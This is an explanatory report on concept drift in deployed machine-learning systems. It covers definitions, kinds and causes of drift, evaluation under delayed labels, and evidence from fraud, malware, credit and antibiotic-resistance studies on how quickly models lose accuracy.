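# Concept drift in deployed machine-learning systems: drift detection versus adaptation by retraining and model ensembles

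## What concept drift is and how a deployed model can respond to it

Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A model learns its rules from past examples, and those rules stay useful only while new cases follow the same pattern. Drift affects spam filters, credit scores, demand forecasts and recommendation systems, for example when spammers change their wording or customers change their tastes while the model stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift*, an overview of the field (Žliobaitė, 2010), traces the term to Schlimmer and Granger, who published a learning algorithm for noisy data in 1986.

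As a running example, suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that each incoming card payment is fraudulent, from inputs such as the amount and the type of device. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes a model with this kind of input and outcome. The bank declines any payment that scores above 10% and approves the rest. Weeks later, after cardholders have read their statements and complained, it finds out which of the approved payments were fraudulent.

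### Concept drift and input shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, fraud or no fraud. The joint probability P(X,Y) is how often a given kind of payment turns up with a given outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of payments, including the share that are large and the share that come from new devices. P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the inputs, which the bank's model estimates. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Input shift, also called covariate shift or virtual drift, is a change in P(X) that need not alter P(Y|X).

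In an invented example, 4% of large payments from new devices are fraudulent, and such payments make up 5% of all payments. These figures show how differently the two changes work.

| | Share of all payments, P(X) | Fraud rate among them, P(Y\|X) | Both together, P(X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| After concept drift | 5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| After input shift | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |

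If the fraud rate among these payments goes from 4% to 12%, the model's old score of 4% is wrong, and the bank approves payments that its 10% rule would decline if the score were correct. If such payments become twice as common and the fraud rate stays at 4%, the score and the decision to approve are still right. Total fraud losses rise in both cases, so a manager who looks only at that total cannot tell whether the model's score is wrong.

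Some concept drift requires no action. A rise from 4% to 8% changes P(Y|X) but not the bank's decision. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) note in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* that, for prediction, a model needs to adapt only to changes that affect the decision. They also note that drift can be local. The change in the table affects one payment in twenty, and the model's scores for the other nineteen are as good as before.

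Input shift can also make a model less accurate. If the training data contained only a few large payments from new devices, the model's estimate for them may have been poor from the start, and the error matters more once the number of such payments doubles. The remedy is different, however. *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments* (Elwell and Polikar, 2011) describes the difference as one between replacing knowledge and supplementing it. Old examples mislead the model after a real change in the relationship between inputs and labels, whereas they remain correct after a shift in inputs alone, and the model only needs more examples of the newly common inputs.

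A third kind of change, called prior shift, is a change in P(Y). For example, fraud may become more common while fraudsters and honest customers each shop exactly as before. By Bayes' rule, this also changes P(Y|X). Suppose transactions with certain features have a 4% fraud rate, which is odds of 1 to 24. If the overall odds of fraud triple, the odds for these transactions become 3 to 24, and their fraud rate rises to about 11%. Prior shift therefore counts as concept drift under the definition above, though some authors treat it as a separate category.

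Definitions in the literature vary more than this. Many authors, including Lu, Liu and colleagues in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), which includes input shift. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift". Žliobaitė argued that the distinction between real and virtual drift is not essential in practice, because P(Y|X) depends on how the inputs are distributed within each class. That dependence is mathematically correct, but a bank deciding whether to keep last year's data needs to know whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changed, so the narrow definition is more useful here.

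### Four courses of drift

Surveys also commonly distinguish four patterns in how drift unfolds. In sudden drift, one relationship replaces another at a single moment, as when criminals get hold of a large batch of stolen card details and the 4% becomes 12% overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new relationships coexist for a while, and the new one accounts for a growing share of cases. In incremental drift, the relationship itself changes in many small steps, from 4% to 4.5% to 5% and so on. In recurring drift, an earlier relationship returns, as when a pattern of fraud from one holiday season reappears in a later one.

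Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse, and Žliobaitė complained in 2010 that authors used "gradual" for both. Halfway through a gradual drift, half of the large payments from new devices belong to a population with 4% fraud and half to one with 12%. Halfway through an incremental drift, all of them carry an 8% risk. The weekly average is 8% in both cases, but in the gradual case the old model is still right about half of the payments. In the incremental case, both the old scores and the eventual new ones are wrong for every payment.

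Recurring drift differs from ordinary seasonality in that nobody knows for certain when the old pattern will return. If the bank knew that fraud tripled every year on 1 December, it could give the model the date as an input. A one-off burst of odd payments is noise, not drift, and a model should not adapt to it.

These labels depend on the time scale. A change that takes three days is sudden for a bank that refits its model every quarter and incremental for one that refits hourly. Researchers usually measure the length of a drift in examples instead of days. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compares detection methods on artificial streams of 40,000 examples each, in which a gradual drift takes 1,000 examples. It also uses two real datasets, on electricity prices and network intrusions, and lists the number of drifts in them as unknown.

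### Late labels and how to score a model on a stream

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment when the true outcome, or label, is known. It is negligible for some tasks, such as forecasting a shop's food sales for the next day, but not for fraud detection. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that on one real system, only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; for a large majority, blocking took up to a week or ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a much longer range for fraud, 30 to 180 days after the decision, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender must wait for the loan to mature.

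The two fraud figures probably measure the time to different events, the blocking of a suspicious card and the final confirmation of a disputed payment. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) similarly distinguishes labels from fraud investigators, which come fairly quickly, from labels from escalated complaints, which often come much later. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks (reversals of payments that cardholders dispute), so the wait has an upper limit.

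Some labels never arrive. When the bank declines a payment, it does not learn whether it was fraudulent, because no one can dispute a payment that never went through. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and Faria, 2026) describes the same gap in lending and medical screening, where the model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

The standard way to evaluate a model on data that arrive over time is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The model makes a prediction for each new example, the evaluator records whether the prediction was right once the label arrives, and only then does the model train on the example. Every test case is therefore new to the model, and the evaluator does not have to set any data aside. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the data into parts and trains on some while testing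 on others, which would ignore time order and let a model train on June's payments before being tested on March's.

A plain average over the whole history would hide drift, because a model that does well in the first half and badly in the second can end up with the same average as one that is mediocre throughout. Evaluators therefore give recent cases more weight. One way is to count only the last so many examples. Another is a fading average,

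E(t) = α × E(t−1) + (1−α) × e(t)

where e(t) is 1 if the latest prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and α is a number slightly below 1. The average has a memory of roughly 1/(1−α) examples, so α = 0.999 gives a memory of about a thousand.

Short windows are unreliable for monitoring rare outcomes. If 0.3% of payments are fraudulent, more than half of all windows of 200 payments contain no fraud. Recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, is then zero divided by zero. Prati and Faria point out that software usually fills in 0 or 1 in such cases, which produces jumps on a monitoring chart that have nothing to do with the model.

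In its simplest form, test-then-train evaluation also assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. The bank may not get the label for a March payment until April, so the score it computes in April describes the model's performance in March. Prati and Faria use an interim estimate that counts each payment still awaiting its label according to the model's own probabilities. In their experiments, this recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision, the share of fraud alerts that turn out to be fraud. The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are. If the model still gives 4% to payments that now carry a 12% risk, the estimate will include 4 frauds per hundred such payments instead of 12. Concept drift causes this kind of error.

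### Ways to change a model, and when

A bank can change its model in two ways. In a full retrain, engineers fit a new model from scratch on a chosen stretch of data, such as the last ninety days of labelled payments, and replace the old model with it. An incremental update adjusts the existing model slightly after each new labelled payment or batch of payments. A model that stays unchanged between full retrains is called a static model.

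A full retrain requires stored data and more computing than incremental updating, but it immediately drops everything outside the chosen training period. Incremental updating is slow to adapt after a sudden change because old patterns disappear only as new examples dilute them. Engineers often train on a sliding window, which keeps the most recent data and drops the rest. Gama and colleagues explain that a short window lets the model follow change quickly, while a long one gives a better model in stable periods because it includes more data.

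That leaves the question of when to act, and there are four main answers.

The bank can run a drift detector, which monitors the model's errors or inputs and raises an alarm when they seem to have changed. The bank then changes the model only after an alarm.

A deployed model can update continuously, every night or with every new label, on the assumption that something is always changing and there is no need to detect when.

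A deployed system can respond to drift with a time-window ensemble, in which several models trained on different periods, perhaps last week, last quarter and last December, vote on each payment. Models that have done well lately get more weight.

An operator can also update the model only when better predictions would save more money than it costs to compute, check and install a new one. The general procedure in Gama and colleagues' survey allows this, since the operator may keep the current model unchanged at any step.

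### Why "active" and "passive" cause confusion

Much of the research literature divides responses to drift into active and passive methods. Elwell and Polikar call a method active if it has a drift detector and updates the model only when the detector finds drift, and passive if it assumes that drift may always be under way and updates the model with each new batch of data. Later authors mostly use the terms the same way.

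Calling methods with a drift detector "active" and methods that update without one "passive" runs against ordinary speech, in which watching a system is passive and changing it is active. Ditzler and Polikar, in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, even use "passive drift detection" to mean updating every time without detecting anything. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) uses the word differently, describing drift in card fraud as "mostly diagnosed passively", when the system's error rate has already gone up. Gama and colleagues prefer "informed" and "blind", and they call blind strategies proactive and informed ones reactive, so a method with a detector is active in one paper and reactive in another.

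Authors also disagree about which methods are active and which are passive. Dynamic Weighted Majority is an ensemble that cuts the weight of each member model that makes a mistake and adds a new member when the ensemble as a whole gets a case wrong. Elwell and Polikar classify it as passive, as do Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026) in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*. Khan and Sadaoui list it as active in their summary table but later call it a passive method with no explicit detection mechanism. The inconsistency could arise because the ensemble responds to errors but never tests whether they amount to a change. Khan and Sadaoui also list Adaptive Random Forest as passive, although they describe it as running a drift detector for each of its decision trees.

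In the rest of this report, "triggered adaptation" means changing a model only after a detector's alarm, and "continuous adaptation" means updating it on a schedule or with every new example, without a detector. "Triggered" has a precedent in Žliobaitė's overview, which divides methods into "trigger based" and "evolving". A single system can use both mechanisms. Adaptive Random Forest, for instance, updates its trees with each new example and also uses detectors to help it replace outdated trees.

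## Why the link between inputs and outcomes changes in human and biological settings

The right response to drift depends partly on why the relationship changed. If the bank can identify the cause, it can sometimes add it to the model as an input. The causes below overlap, and most involve a change in something that affects the outcome but is not one of the model's inputs.

### Hidden context

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes this structure in general terms using the idea of a hidden context, which is anything the outcome depends on but the learner cannot observe. Weather that counts as mild in Siberia does not count as mild in Central Africa, so a program that learns to label weather as mild from temperatures in one place will mislabel it in the other.

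Widmer and Kubat's practical case was a program by Kubat that learned to move jobs from overloaded to underloaded computers in a cluster. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on how often its jobs used the disk and how much processor time and memory they needed. But the program had access only to the lengths of the processor and disk queues. As they point out, the mix of jobs determined what those lengths meant, so the same length could indicate overload one day and normal running the next.

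In probability terms, write C for the hidden context. The probability that the model learns is an average over contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C=c) × P(C=c|X), summed over all contexts c

P(Y|X) can change while every P(Y|X, C=c) stays fixed, because the weights P(C=c|X) can change. For the bank's large payments from new devices, let C be whether criminals hold the card's details. Suppose 40% of these payments are fraudulent when criminals hold the details and none are otherwise. If criminals hold the details for 10% of the payments, the fraud rate is 4%. If a data breach raises that share to 30%, the fraud rate rises to 12%, although the rate for each value of C is unchanged.

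If the bank adds a list of the breached cards to the inputs, the model can learn the 40% and 0% rates separately. A further breach would then change only the mix of payments, which is input shift rather than concept drift. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends on which inputs a model has, so the same criminals can cause concept drift at one bank and input shift at another.

Some context, such as the season, is easy to add to a model's inputs. Income is harder, because a lender may record it only once, when the customer applies. If the customer later loses their job, the risk of default rises while the recorded income stays the same.

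### People change their habits

Honest customers can change the fraud rate even if criminals do nothing different. Suppose a bank before 2020 saw 1,000 payments a month in which a cardholder who had always paid in shops bought something online for the first time. If 120 were fraudulent, the rate was 12%, and the bank declined all 1,000 because its limit was 10%. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed shops, many more people made such purchases. If the honest ones tripled from 880 to 2,640 and the frauds stayed at 120, the rate fell to about 4%. If the bank kept declining these payments, it would turn away mostly honest customers. It would also be slow to notice, because declined payments are never labeled as fraudulent or honest.

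Measured declines from those years are harder to attribute to habits. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* follows a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need admission to hospital. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random admitted child above a random child who was not admitted, and guessing would give 0.5. The predicted risks became less accurate faster than the ranking did. The study's calibration error, which grows as predicted risks move further from actual admission rates, rose from 2.73 to 10.6 because the model increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated at higher risk.

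The inputs changed modestly in the early years, then more from January 2022 onward, almost two years after the first lockdowns. This could be a delayed effect of the pandemic, but a change in how doctors decide on admissions could also have contributed.

People's tastes change even without a crisis. In *An overview of concept drift applications*, Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama discuss film recommendations, where a viewer may come to like different films or use the rating scale differently, or another member of the household may start rating films on the same account. They estimate that drift takes days or weeks in applications that personalise information, and months or years in economic and medical prediction, where the population itself changes.

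### Opponents adapt

Fraudsters, spammers and malware authors have a reason to change exactly the inputs a model relies on. Once a spam filter blocks messages containing a certain word, spammers gain by dropping that word.

Android malware provides some of the longest records of this change. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and labelled them using the verdicts of antivirus programs. They described each app by static features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions its code calls. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year as a first test, then tested on apps from 2016–17 and 2018–25.

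In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 858,859 apps and added features recorded while each app ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The table shows results for LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, here out of 100.

| Benchmark and measure | Test apps from the training period | Later apps | Latest apps |
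|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, static features: F1 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| LAMDA: share of malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| LAMDA: share of harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| McNdroid, static features: F1 | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| McNdroid, behaviour in the sandbox: F1 | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |

The LAMDA detector eventually missed most malware while raising fewer false alarms, as would be expected if the features of later malware resembled those of harmless apps. Haque and colleagues describe how malware authors create this resemblance by calling alternative system functions, using newly introduced services and altering the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for example, has a deliberately garbled manifest.

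Much of the malware had probably changed in what it did, as well as in how its code was disguised. Rewriting an app's code without changing what the app does should leave its behaviour in a sandbox much the same, yet the model trained on behaviour also deteriorated badly. This evidence is not conclusive, because some malware evades sandboxes.

Haque and colleagues attribute the decline partly to attackers and partly to Android updates and changes in how developers write apps. In their experiment, Kamol and colleagues took the list of static features only from 2013 apps, to keep information about the future out of training. The model's input therefore left out permissions and functions that first appeared later.

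The exact scores would not carry over to a live detector. LAMDA aims for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, while some earlier benchmarks use one malicious app in ten. Its results also differ greatly between test years. The two benchmarks are not independent, since they share three researchers and draw on the same public archive of apps.

Recent figures on fraud detection show a decline but don't establish its cause. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift? (2026)* tests fraud detectors on four successive later periods. F1 for the model that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and its PR-AUC, a summary of precision at every level of recall, fell by 46%. The steepest fall came between the second and third periods, when the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers both scores by itself, but a drop of about a tenth in the fraud rate is probably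 too small to explain most of the decline. Fraudsters may have changed their methods, honest customers may have changed their habits, or both.

### Institutions change rules, products and records

An institution can change P(Y|X) abruptly by redefining Y. The common European standard for testing bacteria against antibiotics has a category called "I". It used to mean "intermediate", and researchers grouped it with "resistant". It now means "susceptible, increased exposure", and they group it with "susceptible". Two bacteria with identical measurements can therefore have opposite labels if one was tested before the change and the other after.

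Wiesmann, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, encountered such a redefinition when they compared Swiss data from 2015–2018 with their more recent German data. It affected fewer than 1% of their samples, too few to explain why models trained on one dataset did worse on the other. Redefinitions can be much larger, as when hospitals in the United States replaced their whole system of diagnostic codes in October 2015. Models that used the old codes as inputs had not been trained on the new ones.

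Institutions can also change what an input means. Suppose a mortgage lender stops checking the incomes that applicants report. The income column in its data looks the same, but some applicants now exaggerate, so people who report an income of 60,000 default more often than before.

Lenders can also be slow to react when the economy changes. Žliobaitė and colleagues report that a credit-scoring model takes 9 to 18 months to build and often stays in use for more than five years. Because lenders usually train it on two or more years of records, some of the data behind a decision are at least three years old, and often more than eight. During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many institutions were still scoring applicants with models built on data from early in the decade.

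### The model's own decisions change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which increases the risk of default by making the loan harder to repay.

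For example, suppose that the default rate in a group of borrowers is 6% plus a quarter of the default rate the bank predicts, because the bank charges higher interest when it predicts more risk. The first model learned from loans at a flat interest rate and predicts 6%. Once the bank sets rates by that prediction, 7.5% of the borrowers default. A new model trained on those loans predicts 7.5%, and the default rate rises to about 7.9%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 8%, where they agree, since 6% plus a quarter of 8% is 8%. At that point P(Y|X) is a third higher than it was at the flat interest rate, although the borrowers were no riskier at the outset.

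Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model. Standard learning theory assumes a single distribution D, whichever model is in use.

In their own small example, someone predicts the toss of a biased coin from a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model's predicted chance of heads is ½ + θX, while the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, ε is 0 and the best choice is θ = μ. With feedback, predictions match the outcomes that they bring about when

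θ = μ / (1 − ε)

The same formula gives 6% / (1 − ¼) = 8% for the loan figures. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data its deployment produces gives the same model again. A stable model is not always the best one, and retraining does not always lead to a stable model.

A performative prediction can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

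Economists discussed the problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast would still come true after publication, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In the loan example, a forecast of 8% would come true.

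*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) lists documented cases of predictions influencing the outcomes they predict. Credit ratings affect clients' finances through the interest rates they pay, and price estimates from Zillow, an American property website, affect what houses sell for.

Performative effects explain only some kinds of drift. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the same model always produces the same distribution, so an unchanged model causes one shift when it goes into use and none afterwards. If its performance keeps falling for years, something else is also changing, or people are taking time to react, as malware authors do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)* treats attacks on a model as a form of performative prediction.

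### Organisms evolve

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another. A drug that works against a species one year can therefore fail against it a few years later. One in six bacterial infections worldwide is resistant to standard antibiotics, according to World Health Organization data reported in *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns* (Mishra, 2025). Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations that the organisation tracked.

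A rising resistance rate is prior shift, but a model can fail even when the rate is steady. A mass spectrometer measures the masses of proteins in a bacterial sample within minutes, so a model that predicts resistance from these measurements could give doctors an answer a day earlier than the usual laboratory test. Wiesmann and colleagues, at the university hospital in Münster, Germany, trained such models on samples from 2023 and tested them on samples from the three half-years that followed.

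Within 18 months, AUROC fell by 0.10 for oxacillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, 0.19 for ciprofloxacin resistance in *Escherichia coli*, and 0.25 for piperacillin-tazobactam resistance in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Most resistance rates hardly changed in that time. The *K. pneumoniae* rate was an exception and rose by 7.5%, but a change in the resistance rate cannot explain the other two falls in AUROC.

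The researchers suspect the bacteria changed. They think changes to the equipment had little effect, because the laboratory calibrates the instrument with standard bacteria in each run. They also caution that the models do not necessarily use the proteins that cause resistance. For oxacillin, the protein responsible is too heavy for the mass range they measured, so the model had to use other signs that accompanied resistance, perhaps those of particular strains. Such a sign becomes misleading when other strains spread or when a strain gains or loses a resistance gene. The strain's resistance genes are then a hidden context in Widmer and Kubat's sense.

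Other models for the same task have held up better. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, Yuan, Luk and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from patients in Oxfordshire from 2017 to 2021. The models' performance changed very little between 2022 and 2023 without retraining, when local resistance rates were stable.

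The Oxford models' inputs included each patient's earlier infections and antibiotics, as well as recent resistance rates in the population, which gave them some of the context that Wiesmann and colleagues' models lacked. This may explain the difference, but the comparison is loose because the Oxford models started out weaker (AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 before the laboratory had identified the species) and the test compared only two years.

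### The contrast with physical processes

Morgenstern distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones, and processes under a fixed physical law do differ from social ones. Whether pure water boils depends on its temperature and pressure, and that relationship will be the same in fifty years. If a factory starts running its tanks at higher pressure, only the mix of inputs, P(X), changes.

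A sensor fault can cause concept drift even when the underlying physical relationship stays the same. If a thermometer starts to read two degrees too high, the true temperature still predicts boiling as well as before, but a model that uses the reading becomes less accurate. The remedy is to recalibrate the thermometer rather than retrain the model.

Physical installations also change in ways that their sensors may not record. Žliobaitė and colleagues mention machine parts that wear out or corrode, and a chemical plant whose product quality changes when it switches to another supplier of raw materials. The composition of the raw material is a hidden context, although the laws of chemistry stay the same. Natural systems can drift too. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) lists rainfall records from 1949 to 1999 among the standard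 test data for drift. The climate changed during that period.

Engineered and human systems differ in degree. Engineers can often measure a missing variable, or replace a worn part to restore the old relationship between inputs and outcomes. A bank can record more about its customers and the criminals who target them, but it cannot return either group to its earlier behaviour.

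## Whether drift can be avoided in the long run, and how fast deployed models lose accuracy

If concept drift often comes from factors that a model leaves out, a bank might hope to prevent it by recording more of them. A common argument holds that this cannot work forever for anything that depends on human activity:

1. The outcomes of human activity depend on an open-ended set of factors.
2. Any model includes only finitely many factors.
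3. Sooner or later, some of the omitted factors change.
4. P(Y|X), for the inputs that the model does include, therefore changes too.

### Testing the steps

The first step rests on experience, because nobody can list every influence on a human outcome, but history supports it well. A bank listing the influences on card fraud in 1990 would have left out online shops, which did not exist yet. By contrast, temperature and pressure are still enough to predict whether pure water boils.

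The second step is true of every model, including the one for water, which leaves out almost everything in the world. Leaving out a factor matters only if that factor noticeably affects the outcome.

Including the date as an input removes drift only by definition. Each date then has its own fixed relationship between the other inputs and the outcome, but the model has no examples from future dates. Its predictions for those dates depend on the assumption that the future will resemble some part of the past or continue a trend, and that assumption can fail.

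Over a long enough period the third step is hard to doubt, but things other than omitted factors also change. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, sorts drift by where it starts in a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes. The change can be in an outside variable, in a confounder (a common cause of the inputs and the outcome), or in the equations themselves, as when the mortgage lender in the previous section stops checking incomes. A defender of the argument can reply that the lender's decision is itself an omitted factor, which saves the step but reduces it to the claim that human affairs change.

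The fourth step does not follow from the other three. An omitted factor changes P(Y|X) only if, among cases with identical inputs, it affects the outcome and its distribution changes. Suppose the brand of a customer's phone affects fraud only through the operating system, which the bank records. If one brand becomes more popular, P(Y|X) stays the same.

Small changes can also offset one another. If a hundred independent factors each push the fraud rate for some group of payments up or down by 0.1 percentage points, the typical net change is about 1 point, not 10, because the net change grows with the square root of the number of factors. Large drift usually needs one strong factor or an event, such as a pandemic, that moves many factors in the same direction.

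Changes in human activity are very unlikely to cancel out exactly and forever. Drift in models of human activity is therefore close to certain over decades, although this is a forecast from experience rather than a mathematical proof.

### A seasonal sales example

Adding an input can sometimes remove drift completely, as with the bank's list of breached cards. Suppose a shop predicts how many tubs of ice cream it will sell in a week from a single input, whether it is running a promotion. Its average weekly sales are as follows.

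| | No promotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 200 | 300 |
| Winter | 50 | 100 |

A shop's sales model trained on one summer predicts 300 tubs for a promotion week. In a January promotion week the shop sells 100, so the relationship between promotions and sales appears to have drifted. If the shop adds the season as an input and trains on a full year, the model learns sales with and without a promotion in both summer and winter, and these four numbers still hold the following year. Only the mix of summer and winter weeks changes, which is input shift. Whether the data show drift therefore depends partly on how much history the shop looks at, a problem that *The Window Dilemma* (2026) examines for data streams in general.

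Cai and Ye (2025) saw the same benefit on real data in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*. They found that neural networks for tables of data tend to lose track of trends and cycles. They converted each record's timestamp into repeating waves plus a trend and gave these to the networks as extra inputs, which improved predictions for later periods in every type of model they tested.

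Suppose a rival opens across the street the next June and takes a third of the shop's summer customers. Promotion weeks sell 200 tubs instead of 300, and knowing the season does not help predict the drop. Even if the shop had added a column for rivals, it would have contained "no" for every past week, so no algorithm could have learned the effect of a "yes" from it. The shop can learn that effect only from weeks after the rival opens, when its forecasts are already wrong. A chain with hundreds of shops could learn it sooner, because some of its shops probably already have a rival across the street.

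### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not establish when drift will occur or how large it will be. A lender that replaces its credit model every five years need not care about a change that arrives in year twenty, and a rise in the fraud rate from 4% to 4.1% would count as drift.

Detecting drift does not establish that the change will harm predictions, or that an update would help if it did. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) describes a drift that makes outcomes noisier while the best possible decision rule stays the same. The model's error rises, but what it has learned is still valid, and an update could make it worse.

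Data changes that look dramatic can be harmless. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests a frozen model that sorts text by intent on data altered in several ways, and measures accuracy only on the cases where the model is confident enough to decide. Changing the language raised that accuracy by 0.1 points, while swapping the labels of two pairs of intents lowered it by 9.5 points. In its tests on news headlines from 2012 to 2022, the study counts a year-to-year change only if the frozen model loses at least 2 points, since some years bring no real loss.

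*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) classifies the shifts in 14 datasets as benign or harmful by how much accuracy drops, using a statistical bound to allow for chance. One of the datasets is split at the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which the interest rates used as inputs change abruptly.

### An early measurement on 32 datasets

How fast models decay in practice therefore has to be measured. The cases in the previous section vary widely. Some resistance models lost accuracy steeply within 18 months, while the paediatric admission model declined more slowly over five years. Researchers who publish such cases were often looking for drift, so the cases are a poor guide to what is typical.

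In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early, much-cited attempt to measure systematically how models lose accuracy over time. They tested four standard methods (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets, simulating 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year before a random date and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They then divided the squared error at that later time by the squared error at deployment.

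They reported degradation in 91% of the combinations. The main text gives no threshold for degradation, so the figure may include very small increases in error. A doubling of error can also be less serious than it sounds. If a model explains 90% of the variation in an outcome and its squared error doubles while the variation stays the same, the unexplained share rises from 10% to 20%, and the model still explains 80%.

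The 32 datasets also cover only four subjects: 15 are flight delays at American airports, 11 are share prices, four are waiting times at hospital facilities and two are weather in Basel. They are not 32 independent tests, because the same storms can delay flights at several airports and the same news can move several share prices. The share-price results may also reflect a weakness of some methods. Models built from decision trees cannot forecast a price far above any in their training data, so if a share climbs for years, their errors grow even if the relationship between today's price and tomorrow's stays the same.

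In other respects, the design probably understates decay. Vela and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail when nothing looks wrong, so they excluded any dataset whose outcome changed abruptly.

Some models' errors stayed almost the same for several years on one hospital dataset and one weather dataset. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear model stayed accurate. Errors for flight delays and patient waiting times rose and fell seasonally, although the raw data had no visible seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year, much as in the ice-cream example.

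Vela and colleagues conclude that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the same change in the data can ruin one model and barely affect another, as the weather example shows. A frozen model's average error stays the same as long as P(X,Y) does, so if the error rises steadily with the model's age, something in the data must have changed.

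### Real data and artificial data

Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) asked in *Real vs. Virtual Drift* whether drift harms models as much on real data as on the artificial streams researchers commonly use. Real data usually mix concept drift with input shift. To separate the two, the researchers divided each real dataset into batches from different periods and trained a random forest to reproduce each period's labels. They could then apply one period's labelling rule to another period's inputs, which changes P(Y|X) but not P(X), or keep the rule and change the inputs.

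The researchers used five artificial data streams and five real ones, which covered card payments, electricity prices, network traffic, forest cover and weather in Nebraska. The natural concept drift in the payment and network data was too weak to use, so they created some by flipping labels. They trained five kinds of classifier on 400 examples each, tested them on 200 examples with and without drift, and repeated this 500 times per stream.

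Drift lowered scores significantly in every group. The effect was strong on artificial streams, where concept drift lowered scores more than input shift did. It was much weaker on real data, where input shift lowered most classifiers' scores slightly more than concept drift did. In a later summary, Vaquet and Hinder wrote that loss "only marginally increases" on the real data.

That summary goes a little beyond the experiment, which recorded how often a score fell but not by how much. A model that lost 0.001 in every repetition would count as certain to decline. Still, a probability only slightly above one half means the loss was small compared with the random variation between runs.

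In a second test, Hinder and colleagues added 200 examples from a drifted period to the 400 used for training. On the three real datasets without flipped labels, models trained on the larger set scored better more often than not, although a third of their training data was out of date.

A model trained on only 400 examples makes many mistakes for lack of data, and these can hide the effect of drift. The shortage also makes any extra data valuable, even old data. A bank that trains on millions of payments has much less to gain from outdated ones. The relabelling method may also understate concept drift, because a random forest reproduces only the changes it has learned. The experiment is good evidence that artificial streams exaggerate the harm from drift, but weaker evidence that large deployed models lose little accuracy.

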